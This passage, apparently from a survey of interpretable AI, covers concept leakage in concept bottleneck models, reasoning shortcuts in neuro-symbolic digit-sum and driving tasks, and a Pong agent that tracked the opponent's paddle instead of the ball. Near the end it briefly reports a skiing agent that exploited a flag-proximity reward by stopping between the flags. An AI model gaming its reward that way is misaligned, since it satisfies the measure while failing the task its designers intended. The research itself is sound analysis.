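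Joint training can make leakage much worse. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer is "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers are positive. The model had concepts for only the first two numbers. When both are positive or neither is, they determine the answer. Otherwise it depends on the third number. The two true concepts therefore allow an AUC of at most 0.875. AUC is the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case, with ties counting half. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its two concepts must have carried information about the third number.

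Margeloiu and colleagues found the same problem in the knee x-rays. They trained models with only one of the ten concepts at a time and compared them with a grader that received the concept's true value. The table shows typical errors, and its first column gives the range over the ten concepts.

| Source of the concepts | One concept | All ten |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent model | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
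| Sequential model | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint model | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

With joint training, a single concept output predicted arthritis almost as well as all ten together, and far better than that concept's true value did. An output named after one symptom had become a general score for arthritis. The exact figures depend on how heavily training penalises concept errors.

### Attempts to stop leakage

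Rounding each score to true or false helps, but it discards the model's uncertainty, which *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tries to preserve. Rounding also doesn't always work. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless true-or-false concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the digits. Invented predicates are already true or false, so each can carry less extra information than a score, but a large set could still carry a lot.

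In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) treat leakage as a problem of unfamiliar inputs. Their model combines concept labels with a variational autoencoder, which encourages disentanglement, and gives no answer when a picture differs too much from its training data. In their example, a model trained on fours and fives rejects a 3 because its code is far from the codes for both digits, and an 8 because the decoder reconstructs it badly. They report less leakage with no loss of accuracy. However, a robot that often encounters new objects would get no answer about them when it needed one.

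Two methods from 2026 add a penalty during training. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) limits how much information the concepts carry about the picture while preserving what they carry about the answer. It reports much less leakage and higher accuracy on three image datasets. The penalty should remove irrelevant details, but it's less clear why it would stop "black wing" from carrying information about the species, since the species is the answer. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises information about the answer directly. Its measure of this leakage fell from 0.208 to 0.145, so about 70% remained.

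*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should not try to eliminate leakage, because real sets of concepts are usually incomplete and a model that uses nothing else will be inaccurate. Its bird classifier had only 22 concepts, plus 500 unlabelled elements, which the paper also counts as a form of leakage. Training penalised species errors that remained after setting all 22 concepts to their true values, so the model had to make good use of corrections.

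This model identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independent model with the same 22 concepts. Both models predicted the concepts about equally well, but this one responded better to corrections. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five elements with the largest weights for a species. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why we should call one model interpretable and not the other.

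His evidence does show that corrections can still work despite leakage. His argument from the weights is less convincing, because 500 small contributions can outweigh five large ones, and the extra 26 percentage points of accuracy must come largely from elements that nobody can name. He replies that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. That seems wrong for a model that uses only its named concepts, because a person can trace each mistake to the concepts behind it, even if the model may often misidentify birds. Which model is better depends on whether the user mainly wants correct answers or an account of how the model reached them.

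With his design, unlike the arthritis scores, readers can at least tell which parts of the model they don't understand, provided the extra information stays in separate, unlabelled elements.

### When a name transfers

To decide whether a concept deserves its name, Marconato and colleagues imagine a person with a set of knobs, one for each factor that the person understands. The person turns a knob, watches the machine's elements and works out which element corresponds to it. If the person can then give the element the same name without changing its meaning, the name transfers. The machine's concepts are aligned with the person's if they meet two conditions:

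- **D1:** Each element tracks one factor. While that factor stays fixed, changing the others has no effect on the element.
- **D2:** The relation is monotone. As the factor increases, the average value of the element either always increases or always decreases.

Marconato and colleagues prove that D1 is equivalent to disentanglement (an EMPIDA of 0). To see why they add D2, consider two elements that respond only to a sprite's size:

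| Size | Element A | Element B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 |
| 3 | 30 | 1 |
| 4 | 40 | 3 |

Each element meets D1 and identifies the size exactly. As size increases, A rises steadily, so the name "size" transfers easily. B rises, falls and rises again, so someone who has seen it for sizes 1 and 2 would expect a larger value for size 3, but size 3 has the smallest value. Someone who knew that B encoded size might also read a value of 3 as size 3, when the sprite is size 4.

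People could memorise a four-row table, so D2 isn't strictly necessary here. But the sprites have 40 rotations, and few people would memorise a table that long. Marconato and colleagues describe D2 as a cautious condition that particular applications can relax.

Alignment should also make naming quicker. With ten true-or-false concepts, matching unaligned representations could take up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, labelled examples. With aligned concepts, about ten are enough, because changing each concept once identifies the matching element.

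### What D2 asks of a predicate

Marconato and colleagues don't work out D2 for true-or-false predicates, so we do it here. The average value of a predicate is the probability that it is true. Suppose that `large` is false for sizes 1 and 2 and true for sizes 3 and 4. Its averages are 0, 0, 1 and 1. D2 as printed requires a change at every step, so `large` fails. Every error-free predicate fails when its factor has more than two values, because its average can only be 0 or 1. A noisy version of `large` that is true 5%, 30%, 70% and 95% of the time would pass, although it is clearly worse.

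The natural repair is to allow ties. The predicate must then switch at most once as the factor increases, like `large`. Leaving out predicates that are always true or always false, a scale with n values has

```
2ⁿ − 2        possible predicates
2 × (n − 1)   that switch exactly once
```

With four sizes, 6 of the 14 predicates pass. With the 32 horizontal positions in the sprite images, 62 of about 4.3 billion pass. So the repaired condition excludes nearly all the odd predicates that D1 allows, such as one that holds only for sizes 1, 4 and 5. It also excludes "medium-sized" because that is true only in the middle of the scale, although most people understand it easily.

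D2 is easy to satisfy when the factor is either true or false, such as whether the robot is holding something. A predicate that is true 51% of the time when the robot is holding something and 49% of the time otherwise passes, and so does a perfect detector of an empty hand. A predicate called `holding` therefore needs a separate check that it is accurate and that it tracks holding rather than an empty hand. For shape, D2 is undefined until someone chooses an order for squares, ellipses and hearts.

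Whether "medium-sized" passes depends on what we compare the predicate with. If "medium-sized" is one of the person's concepts, the predicate matches it perfectly and passes. Marconato and colleagues take this view, saying that the person's own vocabulary matters, not the factors that generated the picture.

### Why one leakage test is not enough

Marconato and colleagues prove that aligned concepts cannot leak. They measure leakage, Λ, by how much the concepts improve the best possible predictions of some answer that should not depend on them. In the sprite example, let M be the shape and size outputs, P the position and Y the nearer corner. Then

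```
I(M;Y) ≤ Λ ≤ I(P;Y)
```

where I is the information that one variable carries about another. They also conclude that Λ can be zero only if M contains no information about P. This step assumes that I(M;Y) is at least as large as I(M;P), but the theorem they cite, the data-processing inequality, gives the opposite. Y depends only on position, so M can't tell us more about Y than it does about position.

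Suppose the shape and size outputs reveal only whether a sprite is closer to the top-left or the bottom-right corner. If the sprites are spread evenly over the picture, this doesn't help to distinguish top-right from bottom-left. A test that checks only that distinction would find no leakage, even though the outputs contain information about position. A better test would check several such distinctions, or try to recover the position itself.

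### Concepts that depend on one another

Changing one concept may change others. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a piece of metal that changes colour when it gets hot. Suppose a machine has one element for the metal's temperature in Celsius, another for Fahrenheit and a third for colour. Heating the metal changes all three, while painting it changes only the colour element. If someone does both, the colour element should match the paint. The machine's elements then respond as the person's concepts do, even though temperature and colour are not independent.

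For such cases, Marconato and colleagues allow concepts to form blocks. A machine may mix concepts within a block but not between blocks, and the person must be able to predict how the mixture behaves. They suggest that rotating the axes of a position meets this condition. The slider experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since people struggled with a model whose sliders moved the sprite diagonally. Marconato and colleagues accept that user studies are needed to find out what people can predict.

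The machine may also have its own causal model, which predicts how one of its concepts affects another. Matching the concepts one by one is then not enough. Suppose the machine's temperature and colour elements are both perfectly aligned, but its model contains no link between them. We can predict the effect of heating in two ways:

1. Use the person's model to work out that the metal changes colour, and then translate the result into the machine's concepts.
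2. Translate "heat the metal" into the machine's concepts, and then use the machine's model to predict the result.

Only the first method predicts a new colour. If both methods always agree, the machine's model is what Marconato and colleagues call an aligned causal abstraction of the person's model.

This condition matters for world models because their rules make this kind of prediction. The lava-crossing agent's `at` matches the ordinary idea of location, but the agent's rules could still predict that a second creature moves along with it.

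The framework works less well when concepts define another concept than when they cause it. For example, "moving into lava" is defined by "lava ahead" and "moving ahead", which don't cause it in the way that heat causes a change of colour. The level-by-level test suggested for the sprite measures suits predicates defined in this way better.

### Whose concepts, and when?

On this account, whether a concept is interpretable depends on the person it is meant for. Marconato and colleagues' example is "intraepithelial", which may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to a patient. They criticise their own GlanceNets for aligning concepts with the factors that generate the pictures instead of with a person's vocabulary.

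People can mean different things by the same bird label. An experienced birdwatcher might accept "black wings" for a crow with unusually pale wings, because the label describes crows in general, while a beginner describing the photograph would call it wrong. A majority vote cannot represent both meanings, and we can't infer from a low error rate which one a user has in mind.

Marconato and colleagues point out that a learned concept only has to align with the human one over the cases that people will discuss. An apple classifier, for example, may need a reliable "red" but not a reliable "blue". A name that fits only over a limited range should come with a warning about where it stops fitting.

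The account works less well for concepts that people don't have yet. If interpretability means a match with a person's present vocabulary, a predicate for a new concept is uninterpretable by definition. Yet students in the fictitious chemistry trial learned to apply the two-reaction rule, which they had no word for. The rule stayed the same while the lesson changed their vocabulary.

We could fix this by measuring alignment after a short lesson, in which the person studies the definition or some examples. They would then predict how the predicate responds as each knob turns. This would combine the knobs with the comprehension scores of Muggleton and Schmid, and "this button still needs pressing" in the three-lights puzzle would pass the test. The result would also depend on the quality of the lesson, which seems right, since a poor explanation can make a simple concept seem impossible to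 understand.

Fixing the vocabulary in advance avoids this difficulty, but the vocabulary may lack a concept the model needs. In the three-number experiment, the model had no concept for the third number, so joint training encoded the missing information in the scores for the other two. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that when unrounded scores predict the answer better than rounded ones, experts should consider revising the concepts. They also gave a model a spare unlabelled element, but that element did not reliably represent the missing concept. A learner that invents predicates might do better if it had to define the missing concept separately, because people could then study the definition.

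## Digit sums: correct answers from wrongly grounded concepts

Concept bottleneck models learn each concept from labelled examples. Many systems that combine neural networks with logic don't use these labels, because labelling every concept in every picture is expensive. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, a neural network turns a picture into concepts, and fixed rules derive the answer from them. The usual test case is adding handwritten digits. The network reads two pictures, a rule adds the predicted digits, and the training data give only the correct sum. Pictures of a 4 and a 3 are labelled 7, with no label for either digit.

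A network can produce correct sums while misreading the digits. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) shows that the rules often fail to make a network learn the intended concepts, although it reports that most researchers expected them to.

### Every sum right and every digit wrong

Suppose that every training pair has one even and one odd digit, and that the network reads the digits like this:

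| Written digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's reading | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 8 |

The network reads each even digit as one higher and each odd digit as one lower. When a pair has one even and one odd digit, the two errors cancel, so 4 + 3 becomes 5 + 2 and the sum is still 7. More training pairs of this kind would not help, because the network already gets all of them right. A pair with two even digits reveals the mistake, since 0 + 2 becomes 1 + 3, which gives 4 instead of 2.

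If the training data include all the even-odd pairs, this is the only wrong reading that fits. Let k be the network's reading of 0. To get 0 + 1, 0 + 3 and so on right, the network must read every odd digit as k lower, and therefore every even digit as k higher. If k were 2 or more, it would read 1 as a negative number, so k is either 0 (the correct reading) or 1.

A *reasoning shortcut* is a wrong grounding that still gives the right answers in training. Marconato and colleagues took the term from an earlier paper, *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023). Shortcuts differ from concept leakage, in which an output carries extra information. Here the output named "5" means 4 but carries no extra information.

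### The formal account

Let g be the true concepts in a picture, such as the pair (4, 3), and let β be the rule that turns concepts into an answer. Let α(g) be the network's reading of a picture whose true concepts are g. The network gets every training answer right if

```
β(α(g)) = β(g)   for every g in the training data
```

The correct reading, α(g) = g, always satisfies this condition, and any other α that satisfies it is a shortcut. The general definition also covers networks that output probabilities. For these networks, a shortcut is a distribution over concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but differs from the true distribution.

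This account assumes that the rule is correct, that a picture determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the answer. Shortcuts can therefore arise even when the labels and the rule are correct. Marconato and colleagues identify four factors that affect the number of shortcuts: the rule, the combinations of concepts in the data, the training objective and the design of the network.

### How many shortcuts are there?

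To count the shortcuts, we count the readings that satisfy the condition and subtract one for the correct reading. The formula is simple when the data include every combination of concepts and a single network looks at the whole input at once. If n combinations lead to the same answer, the network can read each of them as any of the n, which gives nⁿ possibilities. We then multiply over all the answers:

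```
number of readings = product over answers y of  n(y)^n(y)
```

Suppose the input is two bits and the answer is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The pairs 00 and 11 give 0, while 01 and 10 give 1. A network can read each pair as either of the two pairs with the same answer, so there are 2² × 2² = 16 possible readings, of which 15 are shortcuts. For the sum of two digits, the same method gives about 5 × 10⁷⁸ readings. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) describes one in which the network reports 8 and 2 for every pair that adds up to 10.

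Networks do learn these shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues tested three well-known methods:

- DeepProbLog calculates the probability of an answer by adding up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to it.
- The semantic loss penalises a network during training for concepts that don't fit the answer.
- Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1.

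For each method, the researchers collected networks that had learned the answers almost perfectly from data that included every combination. All of the networks had learned a shortcut on a three-bit task, and between 83% and 100% had learned one on digit sums.

The researchers then changed the design so that the network read each digit or bit on its own, and the share of shortcuts fell to zero for all three methods. This works for sums because some pairs contain equal digits. Two fours add up to 8, so a network that reads both pictures the same way must read each as 4.

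The result depends on using the same reader for every object. The three-bit answer is 1 when an odd number of bits are 1, so a network with a separate reader for each bit could flip any two of them and still get every answer right.

Wang and colleagues extend this to imperfect networks with a guarantee described in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the field by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025). The guarantee applies when one reader handles all k objects separately and the rule gives different answers for different repeated values, as addition does for 3 + 3 and 4 + 4. The error rate on concepts is then at most proportional to the k-th root of the error rate on answers. With two digits, a 1% error rate on sums could therefore accompany an error rate of about 10% on digits, up to a constant factor. The guarantee does not cover the even-odd data because equal digits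 never appear together there.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. For a task to have no shortcuts, exchanging two concept values must never turn one valid reading into another. The even-odd task meets this condition but still has a shortcut, because turning the correct reading into the wrong one takes five exchanges at once.

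### Remedies on paper

Reconstruction requires a decoder to redraw the picture from the network's output, as in Latplan, so the network has to give different readings to different concepts. Concept labels fix some readings directly. For the three-bit task with a single network that sees all the bits, the formulas of Marconato and colleagues give these totals, each of which includes the correct reading:

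| Training | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 65,536 |
| Answers and labels for one combination per answer | 4,096 |
| Answers and reconstruction | 576 |
| All three | 36 |

Reconstruction would not remove the even-odd shortcut, because the network assigns each digit a different label, so a decoder can learn to draw a 4 whenever it receives the label 5.

Training on several tasks that use the same concepts can also help. If the network also had to give products, the pair 2 and 5 would expose the even-odd shortcut, because the network would compute 3 × 4 = 12 instead of 2 × 5 = 10.

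### Remedies in practice

Marconato and colleagues tested this with only three pairs of digits: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. The table shows how well the networks read the digits, measured by F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Trained on | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Products | 37.6 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
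| Both | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 |

The sums allow one shortcut, which reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4. The products rule it out because 0 × 2 would become 1, so the two tasks together leave only the correct reading. The products alone do not determine how 2 is read, because it appears only with 0. The semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks scored well on products but never read a 2 correctly.

In a harder test, the networks were given 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. All the networks read each digit separately. The paper counts 49 readings that fit, but solving its equations gives six for the even digits and six for the odd ones, or 36 in total. Labels for 4 and 9 should rule out all the wrong readings. For example, if the network reads 4 correctly, it must also read 6 correctly to get 4 + 6 = 10, and the other even digits follow.

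These are the scores for reading digits:

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels and entropy term | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

The entropy term encourages a network to use all ten digits equally often. Without any remedy, sum scores ranged from 85 to 99, so a user who checked only the sums would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

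Labels alone did far worse than expected from the theory. Scores of 0.1 and 0.2 mean the networks misread nearly every digit, including the two with labels. The count of readings applies only to networks that satisfy every training signal perfectly, which these did not. One possible reason is that the researchers chose the training settings for accuracy on sums, which could have given the labels too little weight.

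In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) encode the rules and constraints in a single matrix. They conclude that how a system connects its rules to the network is critical to reducing shortcuts.

### Pedestrians and red lights

Under one driving rule, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports a red light whenever there is a pedestrian will still stop every time. With only these two concepts, three of the four combinations lead to "stop", so the formula gives 3³ × 1 = 27 readings. No set of driving scenes could expose the mistake under this rule, because the wrong concepts give the right action in every scene.

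A new rule could expose the error. Marconato and colleagues imagine reusing the network in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency. The network would classify a pedestrian as a red light, and the ambulance would drive on. The error also affects explanations, since a person who asks why the car stopped for a pedestrian would be told about a red light that isn't there.

The researchers used BDD-OIA, a collection of frames from driving videos, to test whether this happens with real pictures. Each frame has labels for four actions (move forward, stop, turn left and turn right) and 21 concepts, such as a clear road or an obstacle. They trained DeepProbLog on 16,000 frames. They counted more than 10⁶⁹⁰ possible readings for moving forward and stopping alone.

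| Training | Actions (F1) | Concepts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Action labels and entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Action and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Action labels, concept labels and entropy term | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Without concept labels, the system predicted actions slightly better and concepts much worse. For some actions, it assigned the same combination of concepts to every scene. Shortcuts don't explain all of its concept errors, because a network trained only on concept labels also scored just 60.3. The 21-point difference between the system and that network is a better measure of how much leaving out the labels hurts concept prediction. Concept labels did not help with left turns, where many of the labels were wrong.

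Processing each object separately is harder here than with digits. Each digit comes in its own image, but a network has to find the pedestrians and traffic lights within a shared image first.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) introduces rsbench, a collection of tasks for studying the problem. It includes BDD-OIA, with 20 concepts instead of 21, and a similar task with semi-realistic generated scenes. For every task except BDD-OIA, researchers can generate their own data and choose which combinations appear only in the test. For example, they could train a network on even-odd pairs and test it on pairs of even digits. For the stop rule, they would have to compare the concepts with labels, because the actions don't show whether the concepts are right.

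### Models that report their uncertainty

When two readings fit the data equally well, a model could output both. For a picture of a 4 in the even-odd task, it would assign 50% probability to 4 and 50% to 5. A user would then know not to rely on either reading.

Standard training discourages this if the model treats its concepts as independent. Suppose it is also undecided about whether a picture of a 3 shows a 3 or a 2. The four combinations are then equally likely:

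| First digit | Second digit | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | 7 |

A model that treats the two digits as independent and is split evenly between "4 and 3" and "5 and 2" gives the correct sum, 7, a probability of only 50%. Training therefore pushes it to commit to one reading, which may be the wrong one. A model that could represent "either 4 and 3, or 5 and 2" would give 7 a probability of 100% and remain undecided about the digits. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues prove that for methods based on probability, every mixture of perfect readings is also perfect. But the versions of DeepProbLog and the semantic loss that they tested treat concepts as independent, so they can't express most of these mixtures.

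The overview by Marconato and colleagues discusses two ways around this, ensembles and diffusion models. An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks. If half of them learn the even-odd shortcut and half learn the correct reading, the average gives each reading a probability of 50%. But if they all learn the same shortcut, the ensemble will be confident in the wrong reading.

Where the uncertainty estimates work, they also show which concepts need labels. In the task with only products, a model that covered every reading would be certain about 0 and uncertain about 1, 2 and 3.

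### When the rules are learned too

In all these experiments, the designers supplied a correct rule. An agent that invents predicates usually has to learn its rules as well, which gives it more ways to go wrong. Suppose a network outputs one of ten blank symbols instead of a digit, and the system learns a table that gives the sum for each pair of symbols. Any of the 10! (3,628,800) one-to-one assignments of digits to symbols will fit the data, even if the data include every pair, because the system can fill in the table to match. Training on products as well doesn't exclude any of them, because the system can fill in a second table.

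The data limit which digits can share a symbol. If 3 and 4 shared one, the table would give the same answer for 3 + 1 and 4 + 1, so the sums require ten different symbols. If the answer were only whether the sum is odd or even, two symbols would be enough, and the system would have no concept of individual digits. A second task can prevent this merging.

A different assignment of symbols to digits is harmless if the symbols have no preset meaning. A person can look at the pictures that produce `g6`, see that they are all fours, and name the symbol "4". It becomes a problem when designers name the outputs in advance and assume that training will match each name to the intended digit.

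Recodings that mix several concepts are more serious. The four combinations of "lava ahead" and "moving ahead" have 4! = 24 one-to-one recodings into two new predicates. Eight only swap or negate the original concepts. In the other 16, at least one predicate depends on both original concepts, such as "exactly one of lava ahead and moving ahead". If the rules can take any form, they can undo all of these recodings, so no number of extra tasks will exclude them. A preference for short rules would exclude some, but not necessarily the unfamiliar ones, since the unfamiliar predicates gave the simpler model in the three-lights puzzle.

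A label also determines less when the model has to learn the addition rule. If the rule is fixed, one labelled 4 determines all ten digits in the even-odd task. If the model can learn any addition table, the same label determines only the symbol for 4 and leaves 9! (362,880) possible assignments for the other digits. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* proposes one labelled image per digit, which is more than is needed with a fixed addition rule but about right with a learned one.

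Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, study models that learn both concepts and rules, and derive conditions under which the data determine the two together. In their experiments, existing methods often failed to meet these conditions, even when they combined several remedies.

### Invented predicates with and without given primitives

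The lava-crossing agent avoids this problem because its designers supply the primitives. It receives `is_lava` and `wall` as facts, so it can't confuse the two the way a driving network confuses pedestrians with red lights, and its invented predicates inherit this grounding.

Such an agent can still learn a rule that works only in the situations it has met, like the `inv1` rule for locked doors, but anyone who reads the rule can find the mistake. Reading the rule that adds the two digits can't reveal the even-odd shortcut, because that rule is correct.

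Robots that learn to recognise their predicates in images have no such protection. A system that keeps a predicate because it improves planning supervises that predicate only indirectly, much as the sums supervise the digits. UniPred's demonstrations, for example, similarly did not determine what `P_toy_table_0` meant.

A world model provides more checks than a single sum because it has to predict everything that changes after each action. If people supplied the rules for those changes, each rule would act as an additional task that could exclude wrong groundings. But an agent that learns the rules itself can adjust them to fit its groundings. Its prediction errors may then reveal that a predicate has merged two things that behave differently, but not that two predicates have divided the same information in an unfamiliar way.

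## Pong: what readable concepts reveal about an agent's decisions

In the digit tasks, the rules were correct but used incorrect concepts. An agent can also have accurate concepts and base its decisions on the wrong ones. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found an example in Pong, which they describe in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). Pong is an early video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The learning agent controls the right paddle and the game's program controls the left. The first to 21 points wins, so the final margin lies between −21 and 21. The agent followed the opponent's paddle, although most people would expect a good player to follow the ball.

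### How a decision tree exposed the shortcut

The researchers call their agents SCoBots, short for successive concept bottleneck agents. A SCoBot chooses an action in three stages:

1. An object detector lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as position and colour.
2. Fixed functions calculate relations, such as an object's speed or the vertical distance between two objects.
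3. A decision tree compares these numbers with thresholds and picks an action.

In a skiing game, for example, the agent steers right when the horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag is more than 15 pixels. People defined all the properties and relations, so SCoBots invent no predicates and learn only how to use the concepts. A small neural network learns to play by trial and error, and a program called VIPER then converts it into a decision tree.

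When Delfosse and colleagues traced the tree's path for one moment in Pong, the decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. They then found that the opponent's paddle is programmed to follow the ball's height with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

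Watching ordinary games would not have revealed this. The table shows what two possible agents would do, depending on whether the ball and the opponent are above or below the agent's paddle.

| Ball | Opponent | Agent that follows the ball | Agent that follows the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| above | above | up | up |
| above | below | up | down |
| below | above | down | up |
| below | below | down | down |

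The agents differ only in the middle two rows, which rarely occur because the opponent stays so close to the ball's height.

Comparing the concepts' names with their definitions would not have helped either, since "distance between the paddles" means exactly that. Importance maps, similar to the saliency maps used on the bird classifiers, were misleading. For ordinary neural networks trained on Pong, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks sensible.

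### Testing and correcting the agent

The researchers tested their reading of the tree on two modified games. In NoEnemy, the opponent is invisible but plays as usual. In LazyEnemy, it stops moving after it returns the ball. SCoBots and ordinary networks trained on the original game both fell to about the level of random play on NoEnemy.

LazyEnemy is a better test than NoEnemy, where even an agent that used the opponent's position only to aim its shots might fail because the input is unfamiliar. LazyEnemy keeps the opponent visible but breaks its link to the ball just when the agent needs to make a return. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), a program does this by overwriting the opponent's vertical position in the console's memory with its previous value whenever the ball is moving towards the agent.

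To correct the shortcut, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects. The new agents averaged 17.5 points in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for SCoBots that still had the opponent, 16.4 for ordinary networks and 14.6 for people. They also succeeded at NoEnemy, but that was almost guaranteed, because hiding the opponent makes no difference to an agent that never receives it as input.

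Agents also stopped relying on the opponent when the researchers added a reward for staying level with the ball. But rewards based on readable concepts can also go wrong. In the skiing game, a reward for being close to the flags produced an agent that stopped between them, and the researchers had to add another reward for speed.

### Does the correction need symbols?

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, argue that it doesn't. They used the same learning method with different kinds of input. All the agents trained on ordinary Pong, and these are their scores:

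| Input | Pong | Lazy opponent | Hidden opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale pictures | 21.0 | −4.4 | not reported |
| Pictures without the background | 21.0 | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| Plain boxes in place of objects | 21.0 | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| Boxes shaded by type of object | 21.0 | 8.3 | 21.0 |
| A separate layer for each type of object | 21.0 | 12.4 | 21.0 |
| List of object properties | 21.0 | −21.0 | −20.9 |

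The list of properties is the easiest input to read, but it led to the worst results. Removing the background from the pictures almost eliminated the problem. The researchers suggest that networks designed for pictures favour relationships between nearby things, and the ball comes near the agent's paddle when it bounces off it.

So an agent can avoid this shortcut without symbols, and symbols alone don't prevent it. But the agent that received a list of properties still had the opponent in that list, so its failure doesn't count against removing the opponent. The picture-based agents are also hard to inspect. Researchers knew to test them against a lazy opponent because someone had already read a decision tree.

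The problem extends well beyond Pong. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues tested agents on modified versions of 15 games. Most versions were easier than the originals, because a lower score on a harder game might only reflect its difficulty. People who had practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes improved clearly on 13 of the modified games, while most agents did much worse on most of them. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, about 20%, but also did badly on some gameplay changes. Such tests are becoming easier to run because *JAXtari* (2026), a fast new version of the Atari games, includes the lazy opponent as a standard option.

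### Predicates that EXPIL invents

SCoBots can use only the concepts that people give them. Sha, Shindo and colleagues (2024), in *EXPIL*, describe a game-playing system that invents predicates from two supplied measurements, distance and direction. The designers also supply a predicate for whether an object is missing. EXPIL works as follows:

1. A trained agent plays the game, and EXPIL collects 800 states for each action.
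2. It divides distance and direction into narrow ranges and makes a predicate for each, such as "the enemy is at a distance between 0.04 and 0.05".
3. It scores the predicates, keeps the best and searches for rules that combine them.
4. It merges ranges into broader predicates.
5. It learns a weight for each rule by playing the game.

The scores for a predicate p and an action a are

```
necessity   = share of states with action a in which p is true
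sufficiency = share of states with other actions in which p is false
```

In a game called Getout, the player collects a key and takes it to a door while avoiding an enemy. EXPIL invented `InvP1` by merging four distance ranges. Here is the predicate in simplified form, with two of the four printed rules that use it:

```
InvP1 :- distance(enemy, player) in [0.04, 0.08).
jump  :- InvP1, direction(enemy, player) in [4, 8).
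jump  :- InvP1, key is gone, direction(door, player) in [184, 188).
```

Sha and colleagues interpret `InvP1` as a safe distance for jumping over the enemy. The definition is easy to follow, but it contains only a range of distances, so they added the word "safe" themselves.

The last rule is more puzzling because it makes jumping depend on the direction of the door and not on which side the enemy is on. Perhaps the door is in that direction only when the player is on the ground, so the condition stands in for "on the ground". If so, the rule might fail on a map with the door at a different height.

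EXPIL's scores would not help find such substitutes, because they measure only how often a predicate and an action occur together. "The ball is above my paddle" and "the opponent is above my paddle" would get almost the same scores for moving up. EXPIL also learns from another agent's games, so it could easily copy that agent's shortcuts.

The next table gives average scores. NUDGE, an earlier logic-based agent, normally relies on hand-written predicates, but the researchers withheld them to make the comparison fair.

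| Game | Random | People | Neural network | NUDGE | EXPIL | EXPIL's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getout | −22.5 | 13.5 | 3.8 | −26.1 | 13.7 | 27 |
| Loot | 0.6 | 5.7 | 4.5 | −0.2 | 4.3 | 101 |
| Threefish | −0.7 | 2.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 59 |

Agents with the invented predicates clearly outperform NUDGE without predicates. The EXPIL paper also claims that EXPIL outperforms purely neural agents, which is true in two of the three games.

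Neither SCoBots nor EXPIL learns a world model. Their rules state when to jump but don't predict what will happen afterwards. *Memento 3* (2026) describes an agent that does learn a readable model of Pong, as a written rulebook. When the ball or a paddle doesn't move as predicted, the agent revises the rulebook and its code. In one session, it revised the rule for bounces twice. A person who relied on the rulebook would still need to check that the code matched it.

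### From readable symbols to transparent decisions

Even if people understand every symbol, they may be unable to trace a decision to the considerations behind it. One reason is that the symbols depend on perception, which can be inaccurate. SCoBots received their objects from software that reads the console's memory almost perfectly. Delfosse and colleagues also trained network versions with a detector that missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels. These errors made a noticeable difference in only one of the nine games.

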